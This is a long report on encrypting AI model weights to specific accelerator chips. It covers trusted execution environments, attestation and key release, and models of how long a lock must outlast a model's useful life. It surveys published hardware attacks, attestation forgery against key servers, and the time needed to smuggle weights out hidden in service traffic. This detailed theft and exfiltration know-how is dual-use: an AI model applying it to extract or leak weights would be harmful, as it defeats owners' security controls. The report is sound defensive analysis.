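# Encrypting AI model weights to specific chips: time to break the lock versus the useful life of the model

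## What encrypting weights to specific chips does, and who attacks it

Accelerator-bound encryption is meant to protect an AI model from theft by storing it in encrypted form and letting only approved chips obtain the decryption key. Owners want this when a model has to run on machines they do not control, such as those in a cloud company's data centre or a customer's own servers. The encryption algorithm is the strongest part of the system. Attackers may instead exploit flaws in the chip that decrypts the model, break into the server that hands out the key, or bribe an administrator. The encryption can therefore delay theft but not rule it out, and the delay an owner needs depends on how long a stolen copy would stay valuable.

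### Weights, accelerators and theft

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the number of weights in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. To answer a question, a computer combines the user's input with the weights in a long series of multiplications, a process called inference. The order and layout of these multiplications make up the model's architecture.

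Ordinary processors are too slow to run large AI models, so developers use accelerators, specialised chips such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, which have their own fast memory. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examined H100 accelerators, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model would need at least 13 of them, so a lock on the weights has to cover the connections between chips as well as the chips.

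A thief who copies the unencrypted weights and the architecture has the whole product. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research institute RAND, calls weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they condense its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. The thief can run the model on owned or rented accelerators and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that when people run openly published models on their own computers, others are less able to monitor misuse, and the same is true of stolen models. A developer's research ideas are harder to steal whole because, according to RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, they are scattered across source code, documents and people's memories. Weights are stored in files, which makes them easy to steal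 whole but also easy to encrypt.

Companies have long encrypted files on disks and in transit over networks, but this leaves the files exposed while in use. Homomorphic encryption allows computing directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. The weights must therefore exist somewhere in readable form. On an ordinary server, they are readable in main memory and on the links between processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). The operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) or a person with physical access can read them there.

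Confidential computing, a family of commercial chip features, narrows this gap. It creates a trusted execution environment, or TEE, an isolated area of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. Inside the TEE, the chip disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to inspect running programs. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of what it is and what software it runs. NVIDIA brought the feature to its accelerators with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the later Blackwell and Rubin platforms as also supporting it. To provide this protection, the accelerator must be paired with an Intel or AMD main processor that has its own TEE, in the form of a confidential virtual machine isolated from the rest of the computer.

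### The path of an encrypted weight file

Unless training takes place inside a TEE, the developer finishes with readable weights in its own storage, and a thief who copies them at that point needs no key. The developer then encrypts the weights with a data key, and commonly encrypts that data key with a second key held by a key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers of the most dangerous models to destroy the readable originals afterwards, or to train inside a TEE from the start. RAND points out that an additional, less secure copy leaves the weights open to theft however good the rest of the security is.

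The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage because it is useless without the key, which the key server holds. A thief may still steal the file and wait for a way to decrypt it, a strategy security engineers call "harvest now, decrypt later".

Before the model can run, the accelerator has to prove that it is genuine. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how the H100 does this. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a Device Identity Key into the silicon, which is unique to each chip and cannot be changed. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware (its built-in control software) signed by NVIDIA. It then combines its fused secret with fingerprints of that firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign an attestation report containing 64 records of measurements. A verifying program follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with an NVIDIA online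 service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved values. The main processor supplies similar evidence about its own TEE. The weights stay encrypted throughout, and neither chip has the key to them yet.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out the release of the key:

1. A software agent inside the confidential virtual machine sends the evidence to a key broker, a server outside the machine.
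2. The broker passes it to an attestation service, which checks it against policy and may consult NVIDIA's or Intel's own verification service.
3. If the evidence passes, the broker returns a token.
4. The agent presents the token and asks for the model key, which the broker fetches from its store and delivers.

The machine's operator relays these messages and could try to read them. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the TEE therefore includes a temporary public key in its attestation document. The key server uses it to encrypt the weight key, so only that TEE can decrypt it. The weight key then exists in two places, the key server and the TEE.

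In NVIDIA's published architecture, a confidential virtual machine on the main processor receives the key and decrypts the weights into protected memory. An intruder could tap the link to the accelerator, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights again before sending them, using a session key it has agreed with the accelerator. Engines on the accelerator then decrypt them into a protected region of its memory. Because both chips handle decrypted weights, a flaw in the main processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) can expose them even if the accelerator is secure.

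A stricter design gives the weight key to the accelerator alone, so the main processor only forwards data it cannot read. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) ask for this design in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI models against the most capable states. They note that Blackwell's memory isolation still depends on the main processor's TEE.

While the model runs, its weights are readable in the accelerator's memory. Asad and Grunseid describe them as encrypted even there, but their study measured speed and did not examine security. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be readable in that memory for the accelerator to process them, and that a firewall keeps the operator out. They tested the firewall with about 4.2 million reads of the H100's control registers, the addresses a host machine normally uses to control the chip. With confidential mode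 on, 0.02 per cent of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all of those registers do, and the researchers asked the company to explain them.

Splitting a model across several accelerators can expose the traffic between them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves this traffic unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it. The chips destroy their session keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the accelerator resets.

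On eight Blackwell accelerators, Asad and Grunseid found that the protection slowed inference by about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software. The slowdown was 30 to 40 per cent with standard software that lacked their adjustments, and 10 to 13 per cent for training.

### Where the key lives

An owner can bind the decryption key permanently to a chip or keep it on an outside server that releases it for each session. This choice determines what an attacker has to steal.

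With a chip-bound key, the accelerator generates the key inside its TEE and never exports it, and the owner encrypts a copy of the weights that only this chip can decrypt. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's recommendations for the models most in need of protection amount to this design. It leaves no key server to break into and no administrator to bribe. It is also awkward to build, since some current TEEs have no permanent storage and engineers must keep them running without interruption to preserve the key in memory. The greater weakness is that the chip and the encrypted file together contain everything needed for decryption, so an attacker who steals both can work on them for years, and the owner cannot withdraw the key. NVIDIA's accelerators also have a permanent identity key fused into them, but it is used to prove the chip's identity to a verifier, not to encrypt the weights.

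When a server releases the key, the chip holds it only as long as necessary. The owner can log every release and keep the server offline except when a model starts up. The owner can also remove a chip design from the approved list after researchers find a flaw, or refuse all requests once an attacker controls a data centre. An accelerator that a thief unplugs and steals contains no usable key.

Encrypting the weights gives attackers a new target, the system that controls the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits one access policy and decrypts them without touching an accelerator. A cloud company that hosts the key server has comparable power over that server. An owner that runs its own key server avoids this danger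 but has to check attestations correctly, which is difficult to engineer. If it forgets to remove an old, flawed TEE from the approved list, an attacker can start that version and request the key.

Releasing a key for each session also protects less than it may seem to, because the stored file and the data key that opens it normally stay the same from one session to the next. An attacker who has copied the file and captures the key once can read the weights from then on, even if the server later refuses to release the key.

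Under both designs, an attacker who copies the file must also defeat a chip, a key server or a person with authority over one of them to use the weights. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA means its chips to stop threats that include software attacks and basic physical attacks, such as devices that listen on the connections between components, but sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope. An attacker can also avoid the lock by slipping malicious code into the program that handles the weights inside the TEE, or by questioning the model at length and training an imitation on its answers. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

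### The attackers

RAND sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Four kinds of attacker matter most for encrypted weights:

- A criminal group, which wants to sell the model or use it, belongs to OC3, where RAND puts well-known hacking gangs.
- An insider, such as an employee of the developer or the cloud company, is also at OC3, because a robust defence against insiders takes about as much investment as one against criminal syndicates, though the measures partly differ.
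- A foreign state attacking from outside operates at OC4 in the kind of operation that leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred times a year, and at OC5 in the handful to which it gives top priority.
- A host state, on whose territory the data centre stands, falls under OC4 or OC5 by the same test, and can in addition take physical control of the building.

For scale, Thiergart and colleagues compare an OC5 operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

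The host state is a difficult attacker to defend against because it can use laboratories, specialists and perhaps its own chip industry for the sophisticated physical attacks that NVIDIA excludes from its threat model. Seizing a data centre gives it little extra advantage, since confidential computing is already designed for a hostile operator who controls everything outside the TEE.

The lock works against any of these attackers if the time to break it is longer than the cover time. The time to break runs from the start of the attacker's work until the attacker has usable, unencrypted weights. The cover time is how long the weights must stay secret, which here means until the model has lost most of its value to the thief. A lock that resists for two years is enough for a model that a free competitor overtakes in one. It is not enough for a model that stays valuable for five years, because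 a thief who keeps the encrypted file can still use the weights for three years after breaking the lock.

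## How to calculate whether the lock lasts long enough

The term cover time comes from cryptography, where a cipher only has to outlast the need for secrecy. The one-time pad, the only cipher that provides perfect secrecy, needs a random key as long as the message. For a terabyte of weights, the owner would need a terabyte of key and would have to guard it as closely as the weights. According to DevPath's *Recap of Theoretical versus Practical Security*, a summary from a cryptography course, using systems that are breakable in theory is acceptable and even necessary in practice.

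Cover times vary widely. The plan for a military attack needs secrecy only until the attack begins, while a medical record may need it for a lifetime. In *Cover time*, Anderson (1997) gave the example of a senior government minister whose treatment for venereal disease as a teenager could still do harm if it came out decades later. He put the cover time of such records at about 70 years. Each extra bit of key length doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, and computing power was doubling about every 18 months, so each bit added about 18 months of protection. Seventy years is about 47 doublings. Anderson assumed that governments could already search all 64-bit keys, so the records needed about 111 bits, and he recommended 112 to 128.

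The chip is now an easier target than a 128-bit key. The Open University calculates that a machine trying 10^12 keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try every 128-bit key, but only about 20 hours to try every 56-bit key. No rule like Anderson's 18-month one predicts how long the chip's defences will last, so the owner has to estimate this from how long earlier hardware resisted attack.

Organisations preparing for quantum computers, which could break the public-key encryption in general use, make a similar comparison. Mosca (2016), in *The quantum threat to cryptography*, used three quantities:

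- x is the number of years the information has to stay secret.
- y is the number of years an organisation needs to replace its encryption.
- z is the number of years until a quantum computer, or some other advance, breaks the old encryption.

An organisation cannot keep its secrets for the required time if x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years the secrets must stay safe, y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until the old encryption can be broken. The organisation keeps using the old encryption until the replacement is finished, so a message sent just before then must stay secret until year x + y, after the old encryption has failed. Organisations often use this rule, the Mosca inequality, to judge how urgently they must act, according to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*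 (2024).

The inequality also applies to accelerators, where x is the cover time of a model, y is the time for which the owner keeps bringing out new models on one chip generation, and z is the time until an attacker has a working attack on that generation. For chips, z is harder to estimate because an attacker can keep a successful attack secret while the owner goes on using the chip, whereas Mosca could draw on public and fairly gradual progress in building quantum computers.

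### The parts of the time to break

An attack on encrypted weights involves four kinds of work, each of which takes time:

- Development (D) is the work of finding a weakness in the chip design and turning it into a method that works reliably. Attackers can do this on chips they have bought, far from the target.
- Access (A) means obtaining the encrypted file and reaching a chip, or a key server, that will hold the decryption key. A remote criminal may need months for this, while a host state may need hardly any time.
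- Extraction (X) means using the finished method on one particular chip to obtain the key or the readable weights.
- Set-up (S) means gathering enough accelerators and adapting the software until the stolen model answers questions.

If the attacker does these steps one after another, the time to break is T = D + A + X + S. That sum is an upper limit, because the attacker can bribe an administrator or copy the encrypted file while the laboratory is still working on the chip, and can buy the accelerators in advance.

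An attacker does the development once per chip generation but repeats the other steps for each model. All chips of one generation share a design, so a method that works on one of them usually works on the others, which security engineers call a class break. Stealing n models one after another therefore takes D + n × (A + X + S). If development takes 24 months and the other steps take a week in total, the first model takes 24 months and a week. Eight models take 24 months and eight weeks, or about 3.2 months each on average, because each one after the first adds only a week.

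An attacker can also spread the cost of developing an attack over several models. An attack that costs F to develop and c for each use costs F/n + c per model if it is used to steal n models. If several developers run their models on the same chips, the attack may be worth developing even when no single model would justify the cost. An owner who compares F only with the value of its own model will therefore underestimate the number of attackers willing to pay.

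If the manufacturer can fix the flaw with new firmware, and the key server refuses keys to chips running the old version, the attacker has to redo part of the development work. A flaw in the silicon itself remains until the owner replaces the chips. Neither remedy helps an owner who does not know about the attack.

### A worked example

In this example, a chip ships in month 0. An attacker starts work on it immediately, has a class break ready in month 24, and can then extract the key for any model in a week. The owner releases a new model every three months, each with a cover time of six months. Access and set-up take no time.

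The lock protects the month-0 model for 24 months and a week, and each later model for three months less than the one before it. The month-18 model still gets six months and a week, just over its cover time. The month-21 model gets about three months, half its cover time. Every model from month 24 onwards gets a week, however good the encryption is.

For a model released in month m, the lock lasts for

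L(m) = max(D − m, 0) + A + X + S,

and it is long enough if L(m) is at least the cover time C. The last release date that meets this condition is D + A + X + S − C, or just after month 18 in the example. This is the Mosca inequality again: with x = 6 and z = 24, y can be at most 18.

An owner that uses the chip for four years releases 16 models in that time. The lock protects the seven released in months 0 to 18 for their full cover time, the next one for about half of it, and the last eight for a week each. A lock that held for two years fails for half the models because its two years start with the chip, while each model's cover time starts at its own release.

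The owner can lengthen protection by moving new models to a new chip generation by month 18. If the new design also resists for 24 months from its launch, every model gets its six months of protection. A new chip that inherits weaknesses from the old one will resist for less time, because the attacker can reuse much of the earlier work.

The other way is to slow down each theft. If extraction took three months instead of a week, the lock would protect the month-21 model for its whole useful life and later models for three months each. Once the class break exists, A, X and S are the only delays left, so they would have to add up to six months to protect a model released after month 24 for its whole useful life.

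### How much value is left

A fixed cover time treats a model as valuable one day and worthless the next. A smoother alternative is to assume that its value to the thief halves every h months:

V(t) = V0 × 2^(−t/h),

where V0 is the value at release and t the number of months since then. With an illustrative half-life of four months, the thief gets 96 per cent of the original value after one week, 59 per cent after three months and 12.5 per cent after twelve. The percentages for the worked example follow from the same formula.

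| Model released in | Time until the thief has it | Share of value left |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 24 months and a week | 1.5% |
| Month 12 | 12 months and a week | 12% |
| Month 18 | 6 months and a week | 34% |
| Month 21 | 3 months and a week | 57% |
| Month 24 or later | A week | 96% |

The formula also gives the cover time an owner needs to limit the loss. If the owner is willing to let the thief have a fraction f of the value, the cover time is C = h × log2(1/f). With a half-life of four months, that is four months for half the value and about 13 months for a tenth. The six months in the example would leave the thief 35 per cent. If V is the model's monthly income, a thief who starts in month t earns the fraction 2^(−t/h) of all the income the model would have earned from its release onwards.

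The owner does not know when the lock will be broken and has to work with probabilities. In 2015, for example, Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048, a common form of public-key encryption, by 2026 and a one-in-two chance by 2031. Putting the average break date into the formula understates the expected loss. If there is a 50 per cent chance that an attacker has already broken a chip, and the attacker will otherwise break it in 24 months, the average wait is 12 months, for which the formula gives the thief a share of 12.5 per cent. The thief's expected share is 0.5 × 100 per cent + 0.5 × 1.6 per cent, or about 51 per cent. Most of the expected loss comes from the chance of an early break, so evidence about how soon attacks can succeed is more useful to the owner than evidence about the average.

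A model's value doesn't always halve steadily. It may keep nearly all its value until a rival publishes an equally good model for free, then lose most of it within days. If that happens after 12 months, a thief who breaks the lock in month 3 has nearly the full value for nine months, whereas the formula gives 59 per cent at month 3 and less after that. If the lock lasts 13 months, the thief gets almost nothing, compared with 10.5 per cent under the formula.

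Other uses of a model do not depend on its rank. A model that can help someone break into computers or build a weapon can still do so after better models appear, although defenders may catch up. The value then falls towards a floor, which the owner can represent with

V(t) = V0 × [f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)],

where f is now the share that never decays. With f = 0.3 and a half-life of four months, 39 per cent remains after a year, and no delay brings it below 30 per cent. For an owner who considers a theft harmless only below 20 per cent, no finite lock is long enough.

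The half-life also depends on who the thief is. A leading laboratory gains little from a year-old model, but a group with nothing comparable may find it useful for much longer. The formula also leaves out the gain to a laboratory that steals a model early and uses it to improve its own next model.

### One leaking chip among thousands

A popular model runs on thousands of accelerators at once, and a thief needs only one copy. Let p be the probability that a given chip leaks the key within the cover time, and suppose that chips leak independently of one another. All N chips hold with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one leak is

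1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.0001 and N = 10,000, the probability of at least one leak is about 63 per cent, even though each chip is 99.99 per cent reliable. With 1,000 chips the probability is 9.5 per cent, and with 100,000 a leak is practically certain. To keep the risk across 10,000 chips to 1 per cent, p must be about one in a million.

The independence assumption fits accidents and local failures, such as a careless technician or a faulty unit. It does not fit a design flaw, because either all the chips have it or none do. If the chance of such a flaw is 0.0001, the chance of losing the model through it is also 0.0001, whatever the size of the fleet. Once an attacker has a class break, p is the chance that they can get access to a given chip. N is the same whether 10,000 chips sit in one guarded building or are spread among 200 customers, but in the second case the attacker can pick the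 customer with the worst security.

N should count every place that holds the whole key. In NVIDIA's architecture, a leak from the main processor's confidential virtual machine is enough to expose the whole model, so a thief doesn't need to break into every accelerator that a large model runs on. Splitting a model across machines protects it only if each machine receives just the key to its own part.

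*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) calculates the odds of stealing a model that is split across a network of strangers who train and run it together. Each participant holds one of S consecutive blocks of layers, and R copies of every block are in use. An attacker who controls a small share q of the machines, and keeps leaving and rejoining under new names over T time steps, collects every block with a probability of roughly (q × R × T)^S. With q = 0.001, R = 10 and S = 4, that is one in 100 million after a single step and 6 per cent after 50. By around 100 steps the attacker is close to certain to succeed, so splitting the model gives little protection against a patient attacker.

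The proposed remedy is to scramble the weights at intervals with random transformations that cancel out between neighbouring blocks. The model works as before, but blocks taken at different times no longer work together. In the same example, the probability after 100 steps falls to about one in 13,000. Changing the weights every 30 seconds increased response time by 3 per cent and accelerator memory use by 10 per cent. An attacker who tried to repair a mismatched set by further training needed at least 60 per cent of the data required to train from scratch.

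These tests used models of about half a billion and one billion weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a related defence in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, and it did less well. They could undo much of the scrambling in one layer with a calculation that needed little compute, although relearning the whole model was much harder. Scrambling also depends on the thief holding only a few machines at a time. A host state that controls the whole data centre could take every block at the same moment, and blocks taken together fit together.

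### Storing the file and deleting the key

The owner has to count cover time from when the model is released, not from when the file is stolen, because a thief who copies the encrypted file on release day loses little by waiting except part of the model's value. Someone else may also attack the chip years after the thief copied the file.

An owner who keeps the key on a server can defeat this strategy by deleting the key when the model retires. In the worked example, the model is in service from month 12 to month 22, so the key is gone by the time the attack is ready in month 24. The thief then has the complete file and a working attack on the chip, but no chip contains the key, and the only option left is to guess all 128 bits of it.

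Deletion works only under certain conditions:

- The owner has destroyed every copy of the key, including backups and copies held by cloud companies and customers.
- Every accelerator and virtual machine that received the key has erased it.
- The thief did not capture the key while the model was running.
- No readable copy of the weights survives elsewhere.
- The thief cannot decrypt a recording of an earlier key delivery.

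Quantum computers matter for the last condition. A thief can record the encrypted message in which the key server delivers the weight key. According to Mosca, AES-256, a standard cipher for files, would keep 128 bits of strength against a quantum computer, while RSA-2048 would keep none. If the delivery relied on RSA or a similar method, a future quantum computer could recover the weight key from the recording even if the owner had deleted the original. The 26 experts surveyed for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025) expect such machines sooner than earlier editions had suggested. Even a machine five years away would come far too late to threaten a model that loses half its value every four months. A model whose value stays above a high floor would be at risk, but its owner can avoid this by adopting the quantum-resistant methods that Mosca (2015) already considered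 viable in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*.

An owner cannot delete a model's key while the model is in service, because each new session needs it. Deleting the key at retirement protects the weights if the model retires before the lock is broken, however long the file would have stayed valuable. If every model in the example serves for 12 months, those from months 0 to 12 retire by month 24, when the attack arrives, and stay safe permanently, even if they would have kept a floor value. Later models are still running at that point, so the earlier calculation applies to them.

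The owner can periodically re-encrypt the stored file under a new key and delete the old one. If the key changes between January and June, a thief who copied the file in January can't decrypt it with a key captured in June. The thief would have to copy the file again, which is harder the longer copying takes.

### Copying time and compression

Brown and colleagues calculated how long it would take to smuggle a model out of a data centre over the network. Their attacker has already broken into the server and can read the weights, but has no physical access. To avoid notice, the attacker hides the data in the ordinary answers that the service sends to a large number of fake accounts. The time in days is

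T = (M × c) / (E × U × s).

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends to each account per day, U is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the traffic that can carry hidden data. The example uses a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes, with an assumed maximum of 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to a tenth. The assumed chance of detection is 0.1 per cent per day, so a theft that takes T days goes unnoticed with probability 0.999^T. The upper values of U and s give the following times.

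| What each account receives daily | Time at full size | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Time at 1/32 size | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | Over 99.9% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

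The type of service matters even more than compression, because video services produce far more traffic for a thief to hide in than text services do. The calculation assumes a constant detection rate, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness, since a thief who sends more data is presumably easier to notice.

Their experiments only partly support the 32-fold compression. A thief can use computing power to repair the model afterwards, so it can be compressed much more heavily than a model that has to run immediately. They shrank Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they describe as 16-fold compression. After further training on about 0.01 per cent as much data as the original training used, it scored 54.9 per cent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 56.5 per cent before compression. At 0.58 bits per weight, close to the 32-fold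 case, it scored 48.4 per cent, while guessing would score about 25 per cent.

A model with seven billion weights did worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at 1.52 bits per weight, but it also received far less repair training. The paper's most striking figure, 160-fold compression of a 70-billion-weight model, is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and nobody ran the full set of tests on the compressed model. Nobody has tested whether a frontier model would remain usable after 32-fold compression.

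Well-encrypted files can't be compressed, because compression works by finding patterns and good encryption leaves none. Lecture slides from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, define a stream cipher as secure if no test within set limits on data and computation can distinguish its output from random bits with more than a tiny advantage. A program that reliably shortened encrypted files would distinguish them from random files, which almost never shrink. There are too few shorter files to represent them all, so fewer than one in 500 random files can be shortened by ten bits or more.

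Brown and colleagues also tried to make readable weights harder to compress by training a model so that its weights looked more random, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 per cent.

A thief of the encrypted file therefore has to copy it at full size, or leave parts out and lose what they contain. For text and images, copying at full size takes 118 days instead of 3.7. In the worked example, with a half-life of four months, that delay lowers the thief's share of the value of a model released after month 24 from 96 per cent to about half. If the owner changes the key every month, the thief ends up with pieces encrypted under four different keys and needs all four keys. However, the full-size file may be smaller than expected, because many owners already compress weights two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply, and they encrypt the smaller version.

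The benefit disappears if the thief can read the weights inside the server, as Brown and colleagues assume, because the thief can then compress them before sending. The computation might attract attention, though. The benefit also disappears if the thief can reach the storage directly. A 10-gigabit-per-second network link carries 3.6 terabytes in 48 minutes, and a host state or an insider can remove the disks.

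## Laboratory attacks on secure hardware: cost and time

The time to break includes development, the research that makes extraction possible, and extraction, the work of getting a key out of one particular machine. Published attacks on confidential computing chips show that extraction can take minutes, but they provide much less evidence about how long development takes. Most of them target the main processor, which handles the weight key in NVIDIA's published architecture, or the signed reports that a key server relies on. None of the attacks described here read a model out of an accelerator's own memory.

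### Listening to encrypted memory

A server's main memory sits on modules that plug into slots on the motherboard. Intel and AMD processors with a TEE encrypt data before sending it to these modules, so someone who taps the wires sees only ciphertext. Of these TEEs, Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each isolate a whole virtual machine.

In 2025, two research groups showed that tapping the wires can be enough to defeat all three. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that only read the memory traffic. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, which also interferes with the traffic by making several memory addresses point to the same physical location.

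The attacks exploit how server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An eavesdropper cannot decrypt the ciphertext directly but can recognise when a value repeats. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an advisory on the attack of that name, describes the result as a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plain text.

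A dictionary works only for data that takes few different values. A 128-bit block of memory holds eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. Programs that sign messages are easier targets because they repeatedly look up entries in a small table, and the order of the look-ups reveals the secret key. However, the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by a related method, inferring information from encrypted data without decrypting it.

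*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, presented the Membuster attack in 2020. The attack revealed a protected program's patterns of memory use by observing the addresses it used, which the processor did not encrypt. *TEE.fail*, a conference poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in the Georgia Tech and Purdue group, reports that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000 and calls that figure a vast overestimate. The group built its own for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

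The table compares these attacks with two on AMD's secure processor, a small separate processor inside AMD's chips that manages the TEE and protects its secrets.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost and time per machine | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2020) | Protected programs on main processors | Around $170,000 | Physical | Patterns of memory use |
| Voltage attack (2021) | AMD secure processor, three generations | Equipment that disturbs the chip's power supply | Physical | Keys that sign attestation reports |
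| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Physical | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Physical, brief | Reading and writing of protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000; 3 or 15 minutes, depending on the account | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Attestation keys on Intel, signing keys on AMD |
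| Seed extraction (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | No laboratory equipment | Software only | Root secret behind the attestation keys |

The WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SecurityWeek also put the price of the Battering RAM device at $50. According to KU Leuven (2025), a data centre maintenance worker could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace.

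Accounts of TEE.fail differ on how long the attack takes. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, calls it a three-minute attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes. Neither source lists the steps included in its estimate, and the researchers' poster gives no duration.

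The lock is useless whether it takes three minutes or 45 to break. If a model's value halves every four months, a thief still gets 99.98 per cent of it after 45 minutes and practically all of it after three. Only a delay of weeks or months would make a difference, and every extraction time in the table is far shorter.

Goodin reports that one version of the TEE.fail device fits in a 17-inch briefcase and that the attacker does not have to reconnect it after the attack. Attackers who own the server can use a larger device because they don't need to hide it.

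### Attacks on AMD's secure processor

In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used a technique called fault injection, briefly disturbing the supply voltage of AMD's secure processor to make it accept their own code. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD server processors that then supported the TEE. The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports, and an attacker with these keys can fake a report without physical access to the victim's machine.

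*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that fault injection requires more of an attacker than tapping memory does, then describes an attack that needs neither. The attack combines a flaw in how the secure processor decrypts its firmware with another in the controls around the fuses that hold its secrets. Together, the flaws let an attacker extract the root seed of EPYC Milan, AMD's 2021 server processor, using only software.

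Stealing a seed is worse than stealing an ordinary attestation key. AMD derives a separate signing key from the seed for each firmware version, so that a verifier can tell an updated machine from an outdated one. An attacker with the seed can calculate the key for the updated version too. New firmware may stop further thefts, but it does not restore trust in a chip whose seed has already leaked. An owner who wants to keep using Milan processors would have to list the individual chips it trusts.

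### From one key to a stolen model

A key server checks attestation reports to decide whether to release the weight key. An attacker who has extracted a genuine processor's attestation key can sign a report that falsely identifies an ordinary machine, whose memory is fully readable, as a TEE. If the server accepts the report, it sends the weight key to the attacker's machine.

Chuang and colleagues showed that this deception works. They extracted a key from an Intel machine in "UpToDate" status, Intel's rating for fully patched systems, and could then sign false reports on any processor. A thief could therefore buy a server, extract its key at home and send the false report over the network, without entering the owner's data centre. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, gaining access takes only as long as copying the encrypted file and contacting the server.

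The researchers got past the check on the accelerator by presenting a genuine report from an accelerator in a different computer, so they did not have to attack the accelerator itself. Goodin explains that nothing in an NVIDIA report ties it to the virtual machine that presents it. The researchers tested this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running programs inside TEEs. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's check while their work ran unprotected.

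In NVIDIA's published architecture, the main processor's virtual machine receives the weight key, so a forged processor report and a borrowed accelerator report could be enough to obtain it. The stricter design in the SL5 draft standard gives the key only to the accelerator, which should prevent this attack. If the owner encrypts the key so that only the accelerator named in the report can decrypt it, a thief who borrows the report cannot use the encrypted key.

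Attackers can also obtain a shared key without forging an attestation. Secret Network, a blockchain platform, protects its contracts with one master key that all its validating machines share. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key directly from the protected memory of one machine and used it to obtain the master key. A model that runs on thousands of servers under one weight key has the same weakness, because an attacker needs to break only the least protected server.

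Secret Network responded by admitting only machines on a list of known operators and suspending new applications. Sakurai proposes a more general version, in which a data centre's operator signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier and a key server checks this certificate as well as the attestation report. A stolen attestation key is still tied to the chip it came from, so a report signed with it does not match a certified processor. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel systems.

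With such a list, a thief gains nothing by buying a server and breaking it at home, and has to reach one of the listed machines instead. Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot reach one, which is false when the attacker is the operator or the state that controls the building. The list therefore adds the time needed to gain access back into the calculation, but only for outsiders.

### How long the research took

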